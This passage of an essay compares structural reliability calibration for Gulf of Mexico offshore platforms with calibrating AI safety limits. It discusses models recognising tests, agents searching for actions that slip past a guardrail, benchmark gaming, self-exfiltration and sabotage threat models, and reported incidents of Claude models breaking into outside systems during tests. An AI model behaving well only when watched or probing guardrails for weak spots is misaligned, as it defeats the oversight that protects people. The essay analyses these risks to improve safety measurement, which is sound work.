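Here C₁ is the cost of a unit of p, C₀ is the fixed cost of construction, H is the additional cost of a failure, r is the interest rate, and ω is the rate at which structures become obsolete. The formula contains the slope of P but not P itself. Suppose ordinary overloads cause one failure per million structures a year, and gross errors cause nine more regardless of how thick the beams are. The observed failure rate is then ten times the computed one, but the best thickness is the same as it would be without gross errors.

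The argument depends on extra strength doing little or nothing to prevent failures caused by errors, but sometimes it does a lot to prevent them. After several hurricanes, inspectors found platforms with legs that had buckled, broken and been hammered flat by the waves. Some operators told investigators that the gap between the leg and the pile inside it should have been filled with grout but wasn't. According to Energo Engineering's *Assessment of Fixed Offshore Platform Performance in Hurricanes Katrina and Rita* (2007), either the grout or as little as a quarter of an inch more steel would have prevented the first buckle. In such cases, some failures caused by error contribute to the slope of P, and leaving them out makes the recommended design too thin.

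Even where Köhler's argument holds, it concerns only how much to spend on strength. In the example with ten failures per million, making the beams strong enough to halve ordinary overloads would prevent 5% of all failures, while checks that caught a third of the gross errors would prevent 30%.

### Margins that nobody counted

Other omissions make structures safer than the calculation suggests. Engineers use the term "hidden safety" for conservative choices made elsewhere in the design process, such as the snow loads that some countries deliberately set too high on their maps. A designer may also round up to the next available size of beam, or use a simple formula that overstates the wind load on most buildings.

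Redundancy is often the largest hidden margin. Marshall reports that when part of an offshore platform yields, the load moves to other members, which gives the platform about 40% more capacity than its safety factors and the known biases account for. Calculations and experience both showed that the typical platform failed at at least twice its design load.

Hidden safety can disappear when engineers improve their models. Teichgräber (2024), in *On the edge of structural code development*, studied the Eurocode's models of wind and traffic loads and found that replacing a standard model with a more advanced one can raise or lower reliability. A more accurate wind model reduces uncertainty, which makes the structure safer at a given average margin. But if the old model usually overstated the wind, the new one also allows a lighter structure, which can be less safe overall unless the code writers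 adjust the partial factors.

Human error raises the observed failure rate, and hidden safety lowers it. If a country's collapse statistics agreed with the notional probabilities, the two effects could be cancelling out.

### Thousands of platforms in the same storm

Offshore platforms avoid some of these difficulties. Thousands stand in the Gulf of Mexico, a single hurricane can load many to their limits, and failures are common enough to count. Because operators evacuate crews before a hurricane, they can accept a higher risk of collapse than the owner of an office block can.

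Hurricanes Katrina and Rita crossed about 3,000 platforms in 2005 and destroyed 116 fixed ones, or 3.9%. Marshall reports that three hurricanes in the 1960s destroyed 50 of the 1,500 platforms then in the Gulf, and that Ivan, Katrina and Rita together destroyed 130 of 4,000. Both rates are 3.3%, although the platforms and the storms were different.

Such rates are less precise than they look, because sources differ on both how many platforms were destroyed and how many were exposed. For the same three storms in the 1960s, Energo Engineering's *Assessment of Fixed Offshore Platform Performance in Hurricanes Andrew, Lili and Ivan* (2005) lists only 25 destroyed platforms. Its count excludes caissons (platforms on a single large pipe) and may miss unreported losses. The same report lists 28 destroyed platforms for Andrew in 1992. Oil & Gas Journal's *Did anyone outside the offshore oil and gas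 producing industry notice* gives a government estimate that 2,000 platforms had hurricane-force winds in that storm, while the blog Bud's Offshore Energy gives about 700. The loss rate was therefore 1.4% or 4%, depending on which exposure estimate is used.

The observed failure rate also depends on which platforms count as destroyed. Eighteen months after Katrina and Rita, owners had removed or planned to remove another 150 to 200 platforms. Some were too badly damaged to repair, and others were undamaged but had lost the pipeline they depended on.

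The American Petroleum Institute (API) publishes RP 2A, a design standard for fixed platforms, and sorts new platforms by the consequences of failure. No platform designed to the latest rules for L-1, the highest-consequence category, failed in 2004 or 2005. Energo Engineering considers this a validation of those rules, because Hurricanes Katrina and Rita loaded several such platforms to the design level or beyond. But if "several" means ten, the absence of failures is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26% in such a storm.

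Nine of the 116 destroyed platforms had been installed since 2000, and their loss surprised some of the owners. All nine belonged to lower categories, designed for conditions expected once every 50 or 15 years. A platform designed for 15-year conditions has about a 7% chance each year of meeting worse ones, although it may have enough reserve strength to survive them.

Marshall gives actual failure rates of 2.1% to 7.7% in 2004 and 2005, depending on age, for L-2 platforms (the middle category) and older platforms assessed under a comparable rule called A-2. The computed annual risk for an A-2 platform that barely passes its assessment is 6% to 13% in the central Gulf. These figures are of the same order of magnitude, and no one can show even that much agreement for the Eurocode's target. However, the actual rates come from two exceptionally bad years, and many of the platforms were stronger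 than the minimum by an unknown amount.

### Estimating a correction factor

After Andrew, 13 oil companies and the federal regulator paid for a study of individual platforms, described in *Development of bias in analytical predictions based on behavior of platforms* (1996). Researchers repeated it after later storms. They calculated each platform's strength R with the API's method, and its greatest load S from a hindcast, which is a computer reconstruction of the storm's waves. They then asked what correction B would best explain what had happened:

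(R/S)true = B · (R/S)computed

If B is above 1, the API's method is too cautious. The researchers first assumed that B averages 1 with a spread of 30%, then used Bayes' rule to update that assumption for each platform.

One platform had no damage in Hurricane Katrina, although its estimated load of 4,035 kips (a kip is a force of 1,000 pounds) exceeded its computed collapse strength of 3,070. If both figures were exact, B would have to be above 1.31. Because both are uncertain, the estimate of B rose only to 1.23. Another platform was damaged at an estimated load of 999 kips, although it should have had no damage below 1,337, and the estimate of B for that platform fell to 0.77.

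Two platforms in the same part of the Gulf show how much a platform's survival depends on chance. Both had a computed collapse strength of 4,400 kips when Hurricane Ivan struck in 2004. The one under an estimated load of 5,200 kips survived with a few damaged braces, while the one under an estimated 4,800 kips was destroyed.

The combined estimates apply to the jacket, the steel frame that supports the deck:

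| Hurricane | Platforms analysed | Estimate of B |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew, 1992 | 9 | 1.09 |
| Lili, 2002 | 3 | 1.24 |
| Ivan, 2004 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Katrina and Rita, 2005 | 6 | 1.06 |
| All five | 24 | 1.09 |

So the method understated the ratio of strength to load by about 9%. Correcting this reduces the notional failure probability by a much larger proportion. For the beam with an average strength of 100 and an average load of 50, raising the strength by 9% cuts the probability from 0.08% to 0.03% under a normal model of strength, and from 0.005% to 0.0005% under a lognormal one.

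The estimate is too uncertain to support such a change. Many platforms had deck damage even though the hindcast put the waves below deck level, so Energo Engineering repeated the Ivan calculation with the significant wave height, a standard measure of sea roughness, raised by three feet. The estimate rose from 1.00 to 1.14. A three-foot error in wave height therefore has a larger effect than the 9% correction.

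The 24 platforms were also far from a random sample. Owners commission detailed studies when they need to plan repairs, so five of the six platforms analysed for Katrina and Rita were damaged and none was destroyed. Energo Engineering expected that including more platforms that survived Ivan would have raised the estimate for that storm. A later recalibration, *Calibration of Model Uncertainties for Fixed Steel Offshore Platforms* (2020), used 18 platforms in five hurricanes and found the method close to unbiased for jackets.

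The evidence on foundations is clearer. *Development of pile foundation bias factors using observed behavior of platforms* (1996) reports that the piles of several platforms should have failed in Hurricane Andrew but held. The same thing happened in Hurricanes Katrina and Rita, after which only two foundation failures were reported. Neither was confirmed, and divers found that a similar leaning platform had broken in the jacket rather than the foundation. The 2020 recalibration puts the hidden margin for vertical loads on piles at close to 50% in sand but only 5% in clay. A single correction for the whole platform would have averaged these margins, overstating the strength of some platforms and understating that of others.

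### What the API changed

The correction factor influenced the API's rules mainly for existing platforms. The calibration approach developed after Hurricane Andrew became part of RP 2A's procedure for assessing existing platforms, according to *Hurricane Andrew Effects on Offshore Platforms*, a project page from BSEE, the American offshore regulator.

After hurricanes Ivan, Katrina and Rita, the main change was to the design waves. Ward, O'Conner and colleagues concluded in *Responses to hurricanes significant, diverse, widespread* (2007) that most structural failures happened because conditions exceeded the design criteria, and that the design methods had no major deficiencies. They suspected that the database behind the design waves understated storms from before 1945, when few measurements were made far from land. The API therefore recalculated the criteria for each of four regions, using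 only storms since 1950.

In the central Gulf, where warm water from the Loop Current strengthens hurricanes, design waves rose by up to 30% and the forces on platforms by up to 60%. Recommended deck heights rose by up to 24 feet. The criteria for the rest of the Gulf hardly changed. The API issued the new figures in 2007 in three interim bulletins, one on wind and waves, one on new designs and one on existing structures.

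The correction factor could not have revealed this problem, because it compares strength with the load in a storm that has already happened and doesn't account for how often such storms occur. Energo Engineering says its calculation doesn't test the 100-year criteria. An annual failure probability depends on both how often storms occur and how strength compares with load, and counting failures had checked only the second.

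The new design bulletin combined the existing safety factors with the new waves, on the assumption, according to Marshall, that this would give consistent levels of risk. For existing platforms critical to production, the 60% increase in force keeps the annual risk at about 0.25%. That figure is still computed, although part of the model behind it has now been compared with real collapses. It is about 1,900 times the Eurocode's annual target for buildings, so a similar check on buildings would have far fewer failures to compare against.

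### The defence of notional values

Köhler writes that computed risk is "only utilised as a comparative measure" and is a property of the analysis rather than of the structure. If a model leaves out the same things for two similar beams, it can still show which is safer.

Calibrating to earlier codes also cancels many of the model's errors. If a committee considers the beam with an average strength of 100 satisfactory, it will set its target index at 3.16 under the normal model and 3.9 under the lognormal one. The code will require the same beam either way, so not knowing the true tail hardly matters for familiar designs.

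Engineers judge a familiar beam satisfactory from long experience, some of it accidental. According to Teichgräber, Britain used a safety factor of 2.0 for reinforcing steel in the early twentieth century. In 1939, because of a wartime steel shortage, the British Standards Institution cut it to 1.6 for bending and 1.8 for direct tension. After the war, engineers considered the lower factors reasonable and settled on 1.7 for both, having learned without a failure probability that 2.0 was higher than necessary.

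The cancellation fails when the design is unfamiliar. Suppose a new material has a spread of 20% instead of 15%, and the committee keeps its target. To carry the same load, the new beam needs an average strength of 140 under the normal model and 120 under the lognormal one. With a spread of 25%, it needs 242 under the normal model, about two-thirds more than the 144 needed under the lognormal. The two models agreed exactly on the old beam, but they disagree on the new one, and there is no record of satisfactory beams to help choose between them. Köhler therefore warns that a target should apply only to situations sufficiently similar to those it was based on.

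New kinds of structure can also fail in ways that calculations for older kinds did not need to include. Mars, a floating platform tethered to the seabed, survived Hurricane Katrina, but its drilling rig collapsed. Marshall explains that designers had always allowed for motion when they fixed rigs to drill ships, but had overlooked it for platforms like Mars, which stay nearly level in a storm. Such platforms still move sideways, with accelerations comparable to those in an earthquake. The clamps that held their rigs down relied on friction. Designers had assumed the clamped surfaces would be dry, but they could be covered in grease.

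## Could AI safety settings be calibrated to measured failures?

After several hurricanes, engineers could compare the calculated strength of offshore platforms with how they had held up. AI developers can collect this kind of evidence much more easily, because they can run identical copies of a system thousands of times a day, and a failure in a simulation usually harms nobody. They could therefore set a limit on KL divergence or a guardrail threshold the way engineers set a partial safety factor, by working backwards from a stated failure rate. This looks feasible for frequent, minor failures, but rare catastrophes would require an impossible number of trials. A trained system may also recognise a test or learn to get around a limit.

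### What the engineers' procedure would require

Take the limit of 0.05 on the KL at any token, which kept training stable in the TRM experiments. To calibrate it, a developer would need:

1. A defined failure. An update might count as failed if it lowers accuracy on a fixed set of held-out problems by more than two percentage points.
2. A target rate, such as one failed update in 1,000. The right figure depends on what a failure costs and how much a stricter limit slows training.
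3. A population of similar cases, meaning training runs with comparable models, response lengths and software.
4. Measured spread. The developer would train at several limits and record how much the change in accuracy varies, both between updates and between runs.
5. A rule for revising the limit, which states in advance what evidence would change it and who decides.

The developer would then choose the loosest limit that meets the target. A single run can contain thousands of updates, so data are plentiful, although 3,000 clean updates from 30 runs are better evidence than 3,000 from one. It is harder to define the population that a calibration covers. TRM's settings transferred badly from an 8-billion-parameter model to a larger mixture-of-experts model, so those two models probably need separate calibrations.

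A calibrated guardrail threshold would look even more like a partial safety factor. Suppose an agent should never take an action with a true risk of harm above 1%. In simulations, the developer finds that the true risk is typically 1.5 times the guardrail's estimate, and that the natural logarithm of this ratio has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are lognormal, 95% confidence that an action on the threshold meets the 1% limit requires a threshold of

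1% / (1.5 · exp(1.645)) ≈ 0.13%

The guardrail then has a safety factor of about 8. At 99.9% confidence, the factor rises to 33, but that figure depends on the tail of the error distribution, where the developer has little data. Estimates of the strength of concrete have the same problem.

### How many clean trials a target needs

If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives n ≈ 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. The table shows how many trials a developer needs to establish two targets at 95% confidence, depending on how many failures occur:

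| Failures in the test | Target of 7 in 100,000 | Target of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43,000 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 68,000 | 4.7 million |
| 3 | 111,000 | 7.8 million |

The developer has to fix the number of trials in advance, since extending the test after a failure would let them keep testing until the model passes, like repeating a t-test until the result is significant.

A system that only just meets the target will usually fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the target, it has a 22% chance of getting through 43,000 trials without a failure. At a tenth of the target, the chance is 74%. In practice, to prove that a system meets the target, the developer has to make it several times safer than the target requires.

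These numbers are manageable for a chatbot's answers, but the target must also state what the probability covers. The Eurocode's 7 in 100,000 applies to a structure over 50 years, not to each gust of wind. Suppose a developer wanted the same probability that a chatbot with a million queries a day would cause a certain disaster within a year. If every query carried the same independent risk, that risk could be at most about two in ten trillion. Demonstrating it would take 16 trillion trials without a failure, or about 43,000 years at a million a day. Engineers can't count such rare events either, so they measure loads and strengths separately and calculate the probability that load exceeds strength. A developer who did this for an AI system would get a notional failure probability, with the same doubts about the tails of the distributions.

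Dependence between trials can make a large test much weaker than it looks. If 43,000 prompts are variations on 430 templates, and all the variations on a template pass or fail together, the test contains only 430 independent trials. If none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.7%, which is 100 times the target.

Counts published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, show how hard it can be to estimate a failure rate from known incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of about one in 47,000. The fourth was in another set of transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review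 the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases of similar severity.

Four incidents in 481 million is one in 120 million, over 2,500 times lower than the first rate. The larger collection includes many runs that had nothing to do with hacking, so it is the wrong population for estimating how often Claude breaks into systems during a cybersecurity test. Estimates of the loss rate in Hurricane Andrew differed for the same reason, though only by a factor of about three. All four incidents also came from tests that one partner built, in which a misconfiguration left the models connected to the internet, so they may be closer to one fault than to four independent failures.

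### New models and new users

A steel mill can produce beams with the same distribution of strengths for decades, but each new AI model may behave differently from the last, so trials without failures on one model don't establish an upper limit on the failure rate of its successor.

Developers still have to learn something from earlier models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that current ones have severe, undetected misalignment affecting their behaviour across a broad range of situations. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Köhler's warning about reliability targets applies here too, since a target transfers only to cases similar to those it came from.

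A developer could instead calibrate the testing procedure. If every model goes through the same tests with the same margins, the developer can record how often a released model turns out worse than predicted. Structural codes similarly apply one set of factors to beams that no one has built yet. Each model would add a useful measurement of the prediction error for common failures, but the record for serious failures would grow too slowly. Even if 21 models all came from the same population, 20 in a row without a serious failure would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a chance as high as 14% of one in the last model.

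Users can change as well as models, and test conditions can differ from deployment. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a July meeting organised by the research group FAR.AI, lists as one of the field's measurement problems the fact that evaluations use only a fraction of the computing power that models use in deployment. A model with more time to work may succeed at harmful tasks that it failed in the test.

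Engineers handle changing conditions by estimating load and strength separately, and a developer can do something similar with the mix of requests and the failure rate for each kind. Suppose a chatbot fails on one in 10,000 ordinary requests and one in 50 requests in a rarely used language. If that language makes up 0.1% of requests, the overall failure rate is 1.2 in 10,000. If its share grows to 3%, the rate rises to about 7 in 10,000. A developer who has measured both rates can see from usage records when the mix has changed and recalculate the total without new tests. This doesn't help with kinds of requests that nobody thought to test.

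### Tests that a model can recognise

Unlike a beam being tested in a laboratory, a model may recognise the test and behave better during it. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and mistakes only 10% of 43,000 test cases for real use. Only those 4,300 cases provide information about how often it fails in real use, so the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 7 in 100,000 to 7 in 10,000.

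Anthropic's risk report lists another limitation, which is that this "evaluation awareness", a model's awareness that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that such awareness undermines an assessment much more if the model is dangerously misaligned, so the average effect isn't the relevant one. A misaligned model with something to hide has more reason to look for signs of a test, so the share of its trials that are informative could be close to zero.

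Developers can reduce the problem by drawing test cases from recorded conversations with users, which contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, and by counting failures in monitored use. They can also add or remove clues and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. These methods work best for everyday failures. Real conversations rarely give a model the opportunity to do something catastrophic, so developers have to invent those situations, which are easier to recognise as tests.

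### When something searches for the weak spot

Training can find the cases in which a guardrail or a reward model is wrong, whereas the wind load on a frame doesn't shift toward its weakest joint. A safety factor calibrated on ordinary errors may therefore be far too small.

If an agent faces the guardrail with a threshold of 0.13%, it might consider 1,000 equally dangerous versions of a harmful action and propose the one with the lowest estimated risk. If the errors are independent, the lowest estimate is typically about 1/25 of the median estimate. The agent then has an even chance of getting an action with a true risk of 4.7% past the guardrail, which was supposed to stop everything above 1%.

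The developer can include the search in the calibration. To be 95% sure that none of 1,000 versions with a true risk of 1% gets through, the threshold has to drop to about 0.014%, which is nine times stricter. In general, the developer can let agents search for loopholes during testing and calibrate the threshold to the errors they find. But this covers only searches like those in the test. Once an agent has trained against the guardrail, the errors it exploits no longer follow the distribution the developer measured.

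Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, points out that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. Cotra concludes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control.

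Mowshowitz raises a related objection to Anthropic's list of eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself out of the company's control. Dealing with those eight is good evidence that Anthropic can handle unexpected dangers only if the list works like held-out data. Anthropic wrote its defences with the list in mind, so its success on the list is little evidence that it could handle a danger the list omits. Seldonian algorithms keep a separate test set to avoid this mistake.

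### The dispute over proof and measurement

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* concludes that testing isn't enough. It expects AI systems to become at least as critical to safety as infrastructure that society already holds to high standards. It argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate a quantitative guarantee, which experiments alone can't supply. The difficulties with rare failures, recognised tests and adversarial search all support this argument, since a proof that covers every input leaves no untested input for an agent to find.

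But a proof doesn't remove the need for measurement, because its reliability depends on the accuracy of its world model. Under the proposal's formula for errors in that model, a target of 7 in 100,000 over 500 steps allows an error probability of at most 1.4 in ten million per step. Showing this would take about 21 million error-free comparisons of the world model with reality, 500 times the number of failure-free trials needed when testing the whole 500-step task directly.

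Defenders of guarantees can reply that the evidence for a world model doesn't all have to come from one application. Engineers don't retest the laws of mechanics for each bridge, and a model of a drug's chemistry or a robot's motion could draw on similarly broad evidence. This reply is convincing for physical systems with well-understood dynamics, but much weaker for a chatbot, because the world model would have to predict what people do with the chatbot's answers and the specification would have to define harm.

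In an exchange about alignment researcher Paul Christiano's research agenda, participants discussed learning algorithms that work well in practice, although the only proved bound on the resources they need is exponential. One participant argued that experiments could validate such an algorithm because developers would be able to tell whether it was working, and that they would need a provable bound only where something was optimising against the property it guaranteed. Another worried that a later task might be unusually hard, or that a change of context might make many tasks harder at once, and asked whether the plan was to detect this at run time and switch methods.

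This gives two conditions for relying on measurement: failures should be visible, and nothing should be searching for them. A KL limit that prevents training from collapsing meets both, since a collapse is obvious and the optimiser gains nothing from causing one. Calibration could replace the theorem there with little loss. SafeOpt's multiplier meets the second condition, because a drone's dynamics don't adapt to exploit it, but an unsafe trial does damage before anyone can count it. The conformal method of Zhang and colleagues already adjusts the multiplier based on the number of violations counted. A guardrail against a capable agent meets neither condition reliably. Even where both conditions hold, the second participant's worry remains, so a calibrated setting needs its revision rule.

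### What developers and evaluators report

Developers' public risk assessments in 2025 and 2026 were still far from a target like the Eurocode's. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible".

Anthropic's August 2026 report is more mathematical. It divides misalignment risk into several terms and writes each as a product of three factors: the probability that a kind of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. But the report describes these factors in words rather than numbers. It calls unnoticed, severe and widespread misalignment "very unlikely", and says the resulting harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. A reader might take these to mean 5% and 55%,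 which leaves a 2.3% chance of unmitigated harm, or 0.1% and 80%, which leaves 0.02%, over 100 times less. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its terms.

Verbal ratings also make it hard to compare one report with the next, which is the main use of a notional probability. The argument in the August report leads to a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. This was a sensible precaution and in effect a safety factor, but nobody can say how large it was.

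METR has reviewed several of these assessments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, partly because Claude Opus 4 had limited capabilities. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February 2026 report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from models automating research and development was very low. The models had reached the top of the scale on most of the tests, so the finding about their capabilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even a unanimous answer from 16 randomly chosen employees would be consistent with 17% of all staff disagreeing.

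*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) covers that section of the August report. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think. They described their review as relatively lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

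If a model poses little risk only because its capabilities are limited, that low risk can't be used to calibrate a safeguard for a more capable model. An engineer might similarly be right to judge a footbridge safe because no lorry can reach it, but that wouldn't show how much weight the bridge can carry, and each new model is like a heavier load.

It is also becoming harder to show that a model's capabilities are limited. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. METR still judged the model unlikely to be able to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the general trend and on information from Anthropic.

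Developers leave safety buffers between the level of capability that triggers precautions and the level they consider dangerous. An engineer would size such a buffer from the test's measurement errors. If the natural logarithm of a model's true capability varies around the measured value with a standard deviation of 0.3, the buffer must be a factor of 2.5 to cover 99.9% of cases. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the factor rises to 6.4. When a model exceeds the range of the test, the developer can't measure that spread and so can't calculate the buffer.

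Some thresholds include a number, but it isn't a probability of harm. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is twice the rate of progress from before AI assisted with the work. The August report concluded that Anthropic's models had not reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed this early warning threshold by 15 July. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

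Anthropic's August report also changed the wording of its thresholds for AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz expects any leading developer to rewrite a threshold if a model that seems harmless crosses it, and to act on an obvious danger that the wording misses. He thinks acting on such dangers has led to good decisions so far, but he wants much stronger grounds for relaxing a rule when a release is waiting. The American Petroleum Institute also changed its rules after the hurricanes, but it made them stricter where the evidence justified it, and the oil companies had not chosen that evidence to suit a particular platform.

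Calibration would need data from more than one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. This could be a first step towards a shared population, as the study paid for by 13 oil companies was for platforms. Cotra thinks it is too early to verify companies' safety claims, because most are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the underlying evidence, in enough detail for competitors to repeat the work and independent scientists to reach their own conclusions. Slobbe and colleagues could recalculate the safety factor for concrete slabs because they had a large database of other people's tests. To do the same for an AI setting, an outsider would need to know each developer's failures, how many trials were run, and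 the conditions in which the failures occurred.
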